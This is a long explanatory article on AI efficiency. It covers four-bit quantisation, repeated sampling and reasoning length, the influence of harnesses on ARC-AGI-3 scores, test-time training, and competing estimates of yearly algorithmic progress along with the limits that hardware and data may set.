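Storing numbers in fewer bits is called quantisation. A common four-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Each block of numbers therefore shares a scaling factor that maps its largest magnitude to 6.

For example, a block with the weights 0.31, −0.82, 0.03 and 1.20 has a scaling factor of 1.20/6 = 0.2. Dividing the weights by 0.2 gives 1.55, −4.1, 0.15 and 6, which round to 1.5, −4, 0 and 6. Multiplying these by 0.2 gives 0.30, −0.80, 0 and 1.20. The errors are small, although the smallest weight has become 0. If the last weight were 12 instead of 1.20, the scaling factor would be 2 and the restored weights would be 0, −1, 0 and 12. Developers keep blocks small because one outlier can make the whole block inaccurate. Each number takes 4.5 bits in total with an eight-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, as in V4.1-Flash's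 cache, and 4.25 bits with one for every 32.

Rounding a finished model is the simplest approach, but training can also make a model less sensitive to rounding. In quantisation-aware training, the optimiser keeps a precise copy of every weight, and each forward pass uses rounded versions. The gradient then updates the precise copy as if there had been no rounding. The copy is necessary because most updates are much smaller than the gap between adjacent four-bit values and would otherwise be lost.

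DeepSeek used this method after pretraining to reduce V4's expert weights, which make up most of the model, to four bits. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights would take 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits each and 0.85 terabytes at 4.25 bits. This mainly saves memory and the time spent reading weights, since current chips multiply a four-bit number by an eight-bit one no faster than they multiply two eight-bit numbers. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could make that multiplication a third more efficient.

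Some numbers can be rounded more safely than others. In V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek stores the main cache in four bits but uses eight bits for the latest 128 tokens, because rounding those further did more harm.

### Training with fewer bits

In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Tanishq Kumar and colleagues tried to predict how much low precision harms a model by fitting formulas to more than 465 training runs, with models of up to 1.7 billion weights. Training with fewer bits had about the same effect as having fewer weights, and they estimated that training was most efficient at around seven or eight bits. They also found that rounding a finished model does more damage the longer it has trained. Beyond some point, more training text made the rounded model worse, presumably because the model relied on finer differences between its weights.

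Later training runs used fewer than seven bits. In 2025, NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, doing most of the matrix multiplications in four bits, and reported accuracy close to that of an eight-bit run. NVIDIA kept the most sensitive layers at higher precision and rounded gradients at random, so that 0.3 becomes 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise. The errors average out over many steps. A scaling law fitted to one set of methods could not have predicted that better rounding methods would lower the limit.

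Microsoft went further with BitNet b1.58 2B4T (2025), in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1. A weight with three values carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. The model has 2 billion weights, was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and scored about as well as ordinary models of similar size. Those models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using three-valued weights. BitNet keeps higher-precision copies of the weights during training, so it saves memory only when the finished model runs.

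### How much a weight can store

Bits per weight are closer to their lower limit than most quantities in training or decoding. A model with N weights of b bits each can be in at most 2^(Nb) states, so it can't store more than Nb bits of information, whatever the algorithm. Going from 16 bits to 4.25 reduced weight storage by a factor of 3.8, and going from there to 1 bit would reduce it by at most another factor of 4.25. By comparison, DeepSeek's cache shrank by a factor of 437.

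Researchers have also estimated how much information a weight holds in practice. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) trained small models on invented biographies and found that the models could store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. Rounding the weights to eight bits didn't reduce this, but rounding them to four after training cut it to about 0.7. John Morris and colleagues (2025) used random strings, which a model can only memorise, and measured about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the figure only from about 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the bits in a 16-bit weight evidently store nothing the model can recall.

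If a model used 3.6 bits of every weight, developers could cut storage only about 15 per cent below 4.25 bits per weight before the model lost information. If it used 2 bits, they could cut storage by about half. But both estimates come from small models trained on artificial data until they could store no more, and a model trained on ordinary text may have unused capacity.

The limit also applies to the whole model rather than to each weight. A trillion three-valued weights take about 1.6 trillion bits, the same as 100 billion 16-bit weights. A developer can therefore use more weights with fewer bits each without reducing total capacity, but this saves no memory.

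## Sampling, reasoning and weight updates at answer time

Faster decoding and smaller caches reduce the resources needed to produce the same answer. Developers can also use more computation on each question to get a better answer, by having the model make many independent attempts, reason for longer before it answers, or update some of its weights on the question.

Getting better answers this way doesn't necessarily mean the algorithm has improved. Suppose a method answers 60 per cent of questions correctly with 1,000 tokens each and 70 per cent with 10,000. Choosing the second setting raises accuracy by using more tokens, but the algorithm improves only if it reaches 60 per cent with fewer than 1,000 tokens or 70 per cent with fewer than 10,000.

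### Many attempts at one question

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05 and n = 50, this is about 92 per cent. Fifty attempts take 50 times the computation of one, but hardly any more time if there are enough chips to run them in parallel.

The gain is usable only if the software can recognise a correct answer. Picking one of the 50 answers at random gives a correct one only 5 per cent of the time. A perfect checker, such as a program that verifies formal proofs, raises this to 92 per cent. If the checker accepts every correct answer but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones, an average of 2.5 correct and 2.4 wrong answers pass, so a random choice among them is right only about half the time. Further attempts add both kinds in the same proportion, so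 accuracy can't rise above 51 per cent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) covers how to divide computation between attempts and checks when the checks make mistakes, and warns that the benchmark's own definition of a correct answer may be flawed.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check each fix. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt at each, and 56 per cent with 250 attempts at each, counting a bug as solved if any attempt succeeded. If every bug had had the same 15.9 per cent chance of being solved on each attempt, 20 attempts would have solved 97 per cent, so the model must have had almost no chance on many of them.

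When answers can't be checked automatically, the software can choose the most common one (voting) or use a second model to score them. *Large Language Monkeys* found that both methods stop improving after several hundred attempts. Voting helps if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. If the model gives the correct answer 20 per cent of the time and a particular wrong answer 30 per cent, more attempts make voting more likely to choose the wrong answer.

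Raising a benchmark score by the last few points can take far more computation. In December 2024, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs benchmarks of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3-preview, an early reasoning model, with 6 attempts per puzzle and with 1,024. The score rose from 75.7 to 87.5 per cent for 172 times the computation. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, even with 6 attempts the model cost $27 per puzzle, while a person would do one for about $5.

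Better algorithms could also reduce the number of attempts that repeated sampling needs. With a perfect checker, the software can run up to 50 attempts one after another and stop at the first success. It then averages about 18 attempts per question and still solves 92 per cent of the questions, though it takes longer than running all 50 at once. Training that raised p from 0.05 to 0.10 would also cut the number of attempts needed to solve 92 per cent from 50 to about 24.

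### Why reasoning steps extend a fixed network

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. One pass through a 60-layer network can perform only about 60 sequential rounds of computation, because each layer works on the output of the one below. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, which can continue from the earlier result.

Some problems seem to need many rounds. One example is to start with 3 and repeatedly square the number and keep the remainder after division by 77. The first four results are 9, 4, 16 and 25, and each depends on the one before. When the divisor is very large and its factors are unknown, nobody knows a way to skip ahead. A 60-layer network would have great difficulty doing a thousand such squarings in one pass, but it can write down each result and use it for the next.

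In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared transformers with circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. They proved that a transformer with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can also solve if it takes no intermediate steps, but with T steps it can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. They also trained small transformers on repeated squaring and two other problems that are thought to be serial. A few layers were enough with a chain of thought, but without one the models had to be very deep or failed.

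The number of steps also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that, for an input of n tokens, about log n steps add little to what a transformer can compute. With a number of steps proportional to n, a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, though taking that many steps would probably be impractical. These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

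Other researchers have looked for the minimum number of reasoning steps a task requires. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, studied simplified transformers in which each attention head reads a single earlier token. In these models, the number of steps needed to multiply two numbers, or to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input, as *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) summarises. Known methods come within a logarithmic factor of these bounds. As with the bounds on attention, it may still be possible to reduce the number of steps by a large constant factor. Real models also differ from the simplified ones in that they attend to many tokens at once.

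The extra passes help only if the tokens carry results forward. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on what any transformer can do when filler replaces its chain of thought. In its experiments on serial problems, small transformers were always correct with their chains and no better than chance when the chains were erased. It also proves that no shallow computation can write a useful chain for such problems, which limits how far developers can speed up reasoning by generating tokens in parallel. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that diffusion models can't solve inherently serial problems even though they work in several passes.

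### When more reasoning doesn't help

When the same model runs at several reasoning levels, accuracy usually rises with reasoning length and then levels off, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Spending more does not always raise accuracy. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, OpenAI's o3 scored 6.5 per cent at $0.83 per puzzle in 2025. ARC Prize measured 4.9 per cent at $7.55 per puzzle for o3-pro, a version that uses more computation.

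*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models on tasks designed so that longer reasoning might do harm, such as simple counting questions with irrelevant details. Accuracy fell on some of these tasks as the reasoning got longer, but stayed high on standard arithmetic tests. *Reasoning about Reasoning* cites a 2026 study in which longer reasoning went with lower accuracy in mathematics and science. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning does harm, since models probably write more when a question is hard.

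Training can change how reasoning length affects accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that longer reasoning made an untrained audio model collapse and brought no clear benefit after standard reinforcement learning. When the researchers rewarded good reasoning steps, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5 per cent. When they also penalised unnecessary reasoning, accuracy peaked at 77.1 per cent with a much shorter chain of 35 to 40 tokens. The penalty improved the algorithm by the definition above, because the model did slightly better with less computation per answer.

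### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

How much a model gains from reasoning also depends on what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the model's action count with a human baseline rather than measuring the share of games solved. A program called a harness sends each game state to the model and controls how much of the earlier play the model can see.

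ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results for the same model on two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model. It keeps the model's visible notes but discards its private reasoning after each action, and it drops the oldest turns when the history gets too long. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the reasoning and condense long histories (compaction). The costs in the table are for the whole hidden test set.

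| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Standard cost | Adapter score (%) | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | $49,791 | 96.7 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5 | $38,166 | 98.0 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent are the best on each harness and come from different effort levels. At maximum effort on both harnesses, the gap is 36 points. The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning, since Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning on the Adapter than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness.

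Astra also used less computation with the Adapter. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that it solved with both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast. The weights were the same, so the difference came from the procedure around the model. The comparison excludes every game that Astra failed to solve with the Standard harness, so the figures don't cover the hardest cases.

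ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers, and the Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra is also a much better player than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the Adapter. Sol had scored 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness. ARC Prize adds that the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

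Like Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol depends on its harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the output tokens. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1 per cent for the same model on the same games, in a harness that also lets it write and run Python code.

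### What the harness has to preserve

OpenAI gave a score only for its two settings combined. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to separate their effects by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games. The average score was 9 on a close copy of the Standard harness and 72 on the Adapter. Summarizing old turns instead of dropping them was enough to raise the score from 9 to 63. Removing an instruction to take notes then lowered it to 36, and keeping the model's reasoning raised it to 72.

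The evidence is thin, as Lencevicius acknowledges. He counted one run per game and setup, and two runs of the same game with the same setup scored 58 and 18. He also chose games on which the Adapter was already known to help. But Astra's results support the same conclusion. The Adapter raised the score by 61.5 points even with reasoning effort set to none, when there was presumably little or no private reasoning to keep. The most likely cause is better handling of old turns.

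A controlled test by Lencevicius shows more clearly when forgetting matters. A small OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, was given a fact early in a task and needed it later, after it had dropped out of the model's limited history. When the model could look the fact up again, it succeeded every time but used 31 per cent more tokens in the steps that needed the fact. When it couldn't, it succeeded in 7.5 per cent of cases, about what guessing among the ten options would achieve.

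Dropping old turns also made runs cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much as keeping the full history, even though it used 10 to 16 per cent fewer tokens. Providers charge less for input that begins the same way as an earlier request, because they can reuse that request's key-value cache. Deleting the oldest turns changes the beginning, so much of the cache can no longer be reused. The same effect may have contributed to Astra's higher costs on the Standard harness.

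### Gradient steps at answer time

The methods described so far leave the model's weights unchanged. Test-time training updates some of the weights while the model works on a particular text or question. It takes one or more gradient steps on material with known answers, such as worked examples in the prompt. It can also use the prompt itself, by training the model to predict each token from the tokens before it. The weights usually go back to their original values before the next task.

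*GradLev* (2026) writes the update as

θ ← U(θ, ∇ℓ(θ))

where θ stands for the weights, ℓ is the loss on the token that has just appeared, and U is the update rule. In the simplest case, U is an ordinary gradient descent step. Test-time training therefore usually applies gradient descent at a new moment and doesn't replace it. In the *GradLev* formulation, gradient descent is even used twice, because ordinary training first looks for starting weights from which the later updates work well.

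Reasoning can have a similar effect without changing any weights. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) analyses a simplified attention model that estimates the coefficients of a linear formula from examples in its prompt. Each reasoning step changes the estimate by −Γ⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the error on the examples and Γ is a matrix fixed by training. This is gradient descent with a preconditioner. If Γ matched the curvature of the error exactly, one step would be enough, as with Newton's method. Real language models are much more complicated, so this is at most an analogy for how they reason.

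Updating weights efficiently for each user is hard. Training on a text takes about three times the arithmetic of processing it without training, because of the backward pass. The chip also has to load each user's changed weights from memory separately, instead of loading one set for everyone. Current methods therefore tend to change only a small set of "fast weights". *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) says that updating after every token forces the chip to process tokens one at a time, and recommends updating after larger chunks of text instead.

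Models may also need special training to benefit from weight updates at answer time. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tests single gradient steps on models without such training, and finds that writing facts into the weights this way could damage a model's reasoning and the format of its answers. It also notes that methods with reported gains in finding information first trained models on tens of billions of tokens.

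Test-time training has worked best on ARC puzzles, which come with a few solved examples. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues made more examples by rotating or otherwise transforming the solved ones, then briefly trained a language model on each puzzle's examples. This made the model up to six times as accurate as the same kind of model without this training.

The team NVARC used test-time training in its winning entry to the 2025 ARC Prize contest. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the entry scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 per puzzle. Earlier that year, Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Opus 4 had scored 8.6 per cent at $1.93 per puzzle, on a different hidden set. NVARC's entry was more accurate at about a tenth of the cost, but the team had built it for these puzzles, and the $0.20 excludes the cost of preparing it. The entry also combined several techniques, so the result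 doesn't show how much updating weights helped. By September 2026, GPT-6 had reached 95.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't list the cost.

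## Estimates of past progress and of the room left

Comparing two optimisers, or two kinds of attention, measures the effect of a single change. Researchers have also estimated the combined effect of all changes in training by comparing models from different years. They call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as the factor by which the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls each year. Published estimates of this factor range from less than 2 to about 60.

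### Reading the saving from the date

Most of the discussion starts from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered test results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a scaling law in which each training token counts for more as the years pass:

D_eff = D × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

D is the number of training tokens, Y is the model's publication date in years, Y₀ is a reference year and g is a yearly growth rate. The number of weights has a separate growth rate. The amount of arithmetic in training is proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so the two growth rates add. If effective tokens doubled every 12 months and effective weights every 24, effective computation would double every 8 months.

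The actual fit by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also found that the compute needed halves about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold saving each year. The preprint gives a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months, but the published version gives a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to a yearly saving of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. Much of the uncertainty arises because newer models are usually also larger, so a fit can attribute the same improvement to either the date or the size.

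Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold saving, but the researchers warn that they never observed a gain this large in their data. The computation used for training grew about a millionfold over the same period, and the researchers attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to that growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also relies on a 2024 study for its figure of 2 to 6 times a year.

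### Higher estimates from recent models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They assumed that the score C depends on the number of training operations F as

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimates of k, which average 0.168, come from three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta used one recipe at several sizes within each generation. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying F by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

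The estimate depends heavily on which Llama generation is used to set k. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The formula also uses the same k for every model, so it can't account for changes that help more at larger scale.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The analysis fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with the least training computation. On this estimate, the computation needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The figure describes how quickly developers can catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached, and it includes gains from post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning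 that follow pretraining.

Anson Ho, the first author of the two earlier studies, reviewed these estimates in a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. He pointed out that trend lines of this kind are often based on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the training computation. If that rate continued for a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

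Estimates also differ in what they count as training computation. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the computation, a roughly thirtyfold saving if the teacher's own training is not counted. The 2024 fit also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Ho accepts that dropping this assumption could change his own result by a factor of up to nine. His best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

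### Two changes that help more at larger scale

All these studies infer progress from models that other people trained. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They started with a small modern transformer, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the computation.

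Together, the tested changes made the modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that most language models used before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so combining improvements from separate papers can overstate progress considerably. Published estimates for three changes the study did not test (better data, better tokenisers and dividing the model into experts) raised the total to about 76, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

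They then trained both kinds of network at several sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted the part of the loss above an irreducible 1.9:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

C is now the number of training operations. By these rounded formulas, an LSTM needs about 15 times as much computation to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁶ operations, and about 3,000 times as much to match one trained with 10²². Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4, even without any improvement to the transformer.

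A correction to how developers scaled their models also helped more at larger sizes. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most extra computation on more weights. DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that the number of training tokens should grow as fast as the number of weights. The correction hardly mattered for small models, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of training in 2023.

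In the current version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7 to the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 to everything else, for a product of about 3,360. They compare the logarithms of the gains, because the gains multiply, and on that scale the first two account for 88 per cent of the total. The first version of the paper explained a factor of 6,930. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works from that version and likewise leaves only about 2.6 for gains that don't depend on scale, or roughly 9 per cent a year.

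The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest LSTM had about 20 million weights and the formulas have to hold over five further orders of magnitude of computation. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter can move the total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even when the curves still pass through the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations. LSTMs might also scale better if they were tuned as much as transformers have been. The match with the earlier estimate is looser than it appears, because Gundlach and colleagues compare their 11 years of progress with a 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated for nine years. If the gain doubled every 8 months, it would reach about 93,000-fold in 11 years, and the two estimates would differ by a factor of 28 instead of 6.5.

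The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline, whatever the exact total. Suppose developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer each year, using more computation each time. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

### The argument for less than tenfold since 2018

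Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, looks only at the core learning algorithm, which includes the architecture, optimiser and tokeniser. He thinks that improvements to it since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have raised efficiency by less than a factor of 10, or about 30 per cent a year. To estimate this, he multiplies rough factors of 2 to 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes combined, and 2 for newer techniques, including Muon.

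Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that such figures count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers the share of their arithmetic capacity it can use from 60 to 40 per cent. If its engineers bring the share back to 60, they might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But anyone who also counts the new chips at full capacity has already included that gain in the growth of computation.

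Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a program by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from code suited to the hardware and 8 from better training text. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show that his account is possible, but other divisions would fit just as well.

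One commenter on the post listed more than a dozen techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and credited Muon alone with a factor of 2. Partly in response, Byrnes raised his estimate of the total from 3–5 to 10. The factor of 2 for Muon is too high, judging by careful comparisons that found speed-ups of 1.1 to 1.4 over well-tuned AdamW.

Another commenter argued that tiny experiments could easily miss improvements that matter only in large models. Byrnes can't easily dismiss this, because his own explanation of the 8-month figure relies on a gain that small experiments understate. The paper he relies on also contains some evidence for the commenter's point. Gundlach and colleagues treat the smaller changes to the transformer as equally useful at every scale, but undoing four of them lowered the fitted exponent from 0.093 to 0.089. That difference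 would nearly double the four changes' combined benefit as compute grows from 10¹⁶ to 10²² operations.

Another objection is that the total should include reinforcement learning, since a small model trained with it can match a much larger model trained without it. Byrnes agrees that reinforcement learning matters but counts it separately, along with better data and longer context. His figure is therefore an informed guess about one part of progress, and he says he has never trained a language model.

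### Better text or better algorithms

Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, but he doubts that architecture and optimisers could explain so much progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are fairly similar in design, yet at that rate DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years later, would be nearly a million times as efficient. He thinks better data explains most of the difference. Developers now filter web text heavily, pay experts to write examples, and train on text that other models produced for a particular purpose.

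Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, makes the same case by comparing two open models. Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but does far better on benchmarks, which Millidge attributes to training text that closely resembles the test tasks. In a comment on the post, one of Gundlach's co-authors cautioned that their paper's results can't settle the question. They measured loss on a fixed kind of text, and better training data may hardly change that loss, whereas Millidge is interested in performance on tasks.

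Millidge proposed training old and new recipes on old and new data to see how much of the gains came from each. Patel and Han (2026) did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, using seven model recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and seven collections of text from 2019 to 2025. They used up to 10¹⁹ operations per model and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. The newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

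Patel and Han's joint figure of 1.57 times a year compounds to about 15 times over six years, compared with 44 times if the two separate gains had multiplied. Their models were very small, and they suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from poor text too. They add that much architecture research has made large training runs possible, a benefit their measure leaves out.

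The table sets these estimates side by side.

| Estimate | What it counts | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Recipes and text, in small experiments, judged by easy tests | 1.57 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mainly architecture and scaling, extrapolated from small experiments, judged by loss | 2.1 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining of published models, judged by loss | 2.8 |
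| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pretraining of published models, judged by benchmarks | 6 |
| MIRI | Pretraining and post-training of published models | 16–60 |

Estimates of past progress from experiments are lower than those from published models, partly because small experiments miss gains that appear at scale, and partly because published models also benefit from post-training, distillation and training text aimed at the tests.

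### The optimiser's share

Optimisers account for a small part of the progress in all these estimates. Gundlach and colleagues found that replacing plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam cut the computation needed by less than a factor of 2 and hardly changed the scaling exponent. In Patel and Han's experiment, the factor of 3.7 combines the effect of the optimiser with those of changes to the position encoding, normalisation, initial weights and learning-rate schedule. The largest speed-up that Wen, Hall and colleagues measured over tuned AdamW was a factor of 1.4. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, the field as a whole saves that much in about 4 months.

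These accounts may understate what optimisers contribute. Gundlach and colleagues used batches of 128 short sequences (about 16,000 tokens) and could hardly train a transformer with plain gradient descent on larger batches. Better optimisers help most clearly with large batches, where they save steps and elapsed time, but a count of arithmetic operations doesn't measure that saving.

### Comparisons with human learning

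Past efficiency gains don't show how much room for improvement is left. Comparing AI models with a learner that needs less data, such as a child, is a more direct approach. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters up to about 100 million words by the age of 13. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 250,000 times as much language.

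The comparison's weakest assumption is that words are the right measure of what a child learns from. Children also see, touch and act, and evolution shaped their brains before they heard anything. V4-Pro has also learned programming languages and specialist facts that no 13-year-old knows. The comparison still shows that learning to use language well doesn't require trillions of words, at least for a learner with a body and a human brain.

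The gap is very different when measured in computation. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to match the brain, with a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. At 10¹⁵, a child's brain would perform about 4 × 10²³ operations in 13 years. Training V4-Pro took about 10²⁵, at six operations per token for each of its 49 billion active weights. That is about 24 times the child's total, but across Carlsmith's range the figure runs from 2,400 times to a quarter. The comparison depends mainly on how much arithmetic is needed to match a neuron's activity, which nobody knows. If the top of the range is right, the brain is no evidence that training could take less arithmetic.

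In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from little data in recent years. He thinks developers have mainly given them more varied and better data. If he is right, estimates of algorithmic progress have risen steeply while the gap between models and humans in learning from little data has hardly narrowed.

Developers might not need to close that gap to keep improving their models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI systems would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow very rapid progress but probably not prevent it. This forecast of the speed of progress doesn't establish how little data a learner could need.

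### Limits set by hardware and physics

For some parts of training, the room left is easy to calculate. Byrnes notes that a program can't use more than 100 per cent of a chip's arithmetic capacity. According to figures from one of his commenters, Meta used 38 to 43 per cent when it trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips. Perfect code could have made that run at most 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast. This limit assumes the same chips and arithmetic, so it doesn't apply to a better learning algorithm, which would change the arithmetic.

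Physics allows far larger savings in energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A chip that draws 700 watts and performs 10¹⁵ operations per second uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, over 200 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Each operation handles many bits, so the real gap is smaller. More importantly, Landauer's principle limits the energy per operation, not the number of operations learning requires.

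Any training program must write each weight at least once, so producing V4-Pro takes at least 1.6 trillion operations, about one six-trillionth of the number its training used. A program could reach this limit only if it already contained the right weights. The true minimum must lie between this limit and the number used, and the proved lower bounds for optimisers don't narrow the range, because they only give exponents for worst-case problems.

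### Why a trend doesn't locate a floor

A steady trend can continue until just before it reaches a floor. Suppose the compute needed for training halves every 8 months in two fields, and the floor is about 1,000 times below the starting level in one and a million times below it in the other. The first field reaches its floor after ten halvings, or nearly seven years. Until then the two records are identical, so nobody could tell from them which field was about to stop improving. Faster code alone can also produce measured progress without any better learning, as it did on Anthropic's training-code task.

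A slowing trend is just as hard to interpret. In the example of the expert-based transformers, the 63 per cent yearly gain over an LSTM comes entirely from larger training runs. If developers stopped increasing the computation, the yearly gain would immediately drop to zero, even though the algorithms would be no closer to a limit. Slower growth in computation could also lead developers to overlook good ideas, because a method that helps only in large models looks unremarkable in small tests.

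Large improvements may also be too rare to form a trend. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to transformers. Before 2017, someone who measured only improvements to LSTMs could have seen progress slow and concluded that language models were close to their limit.
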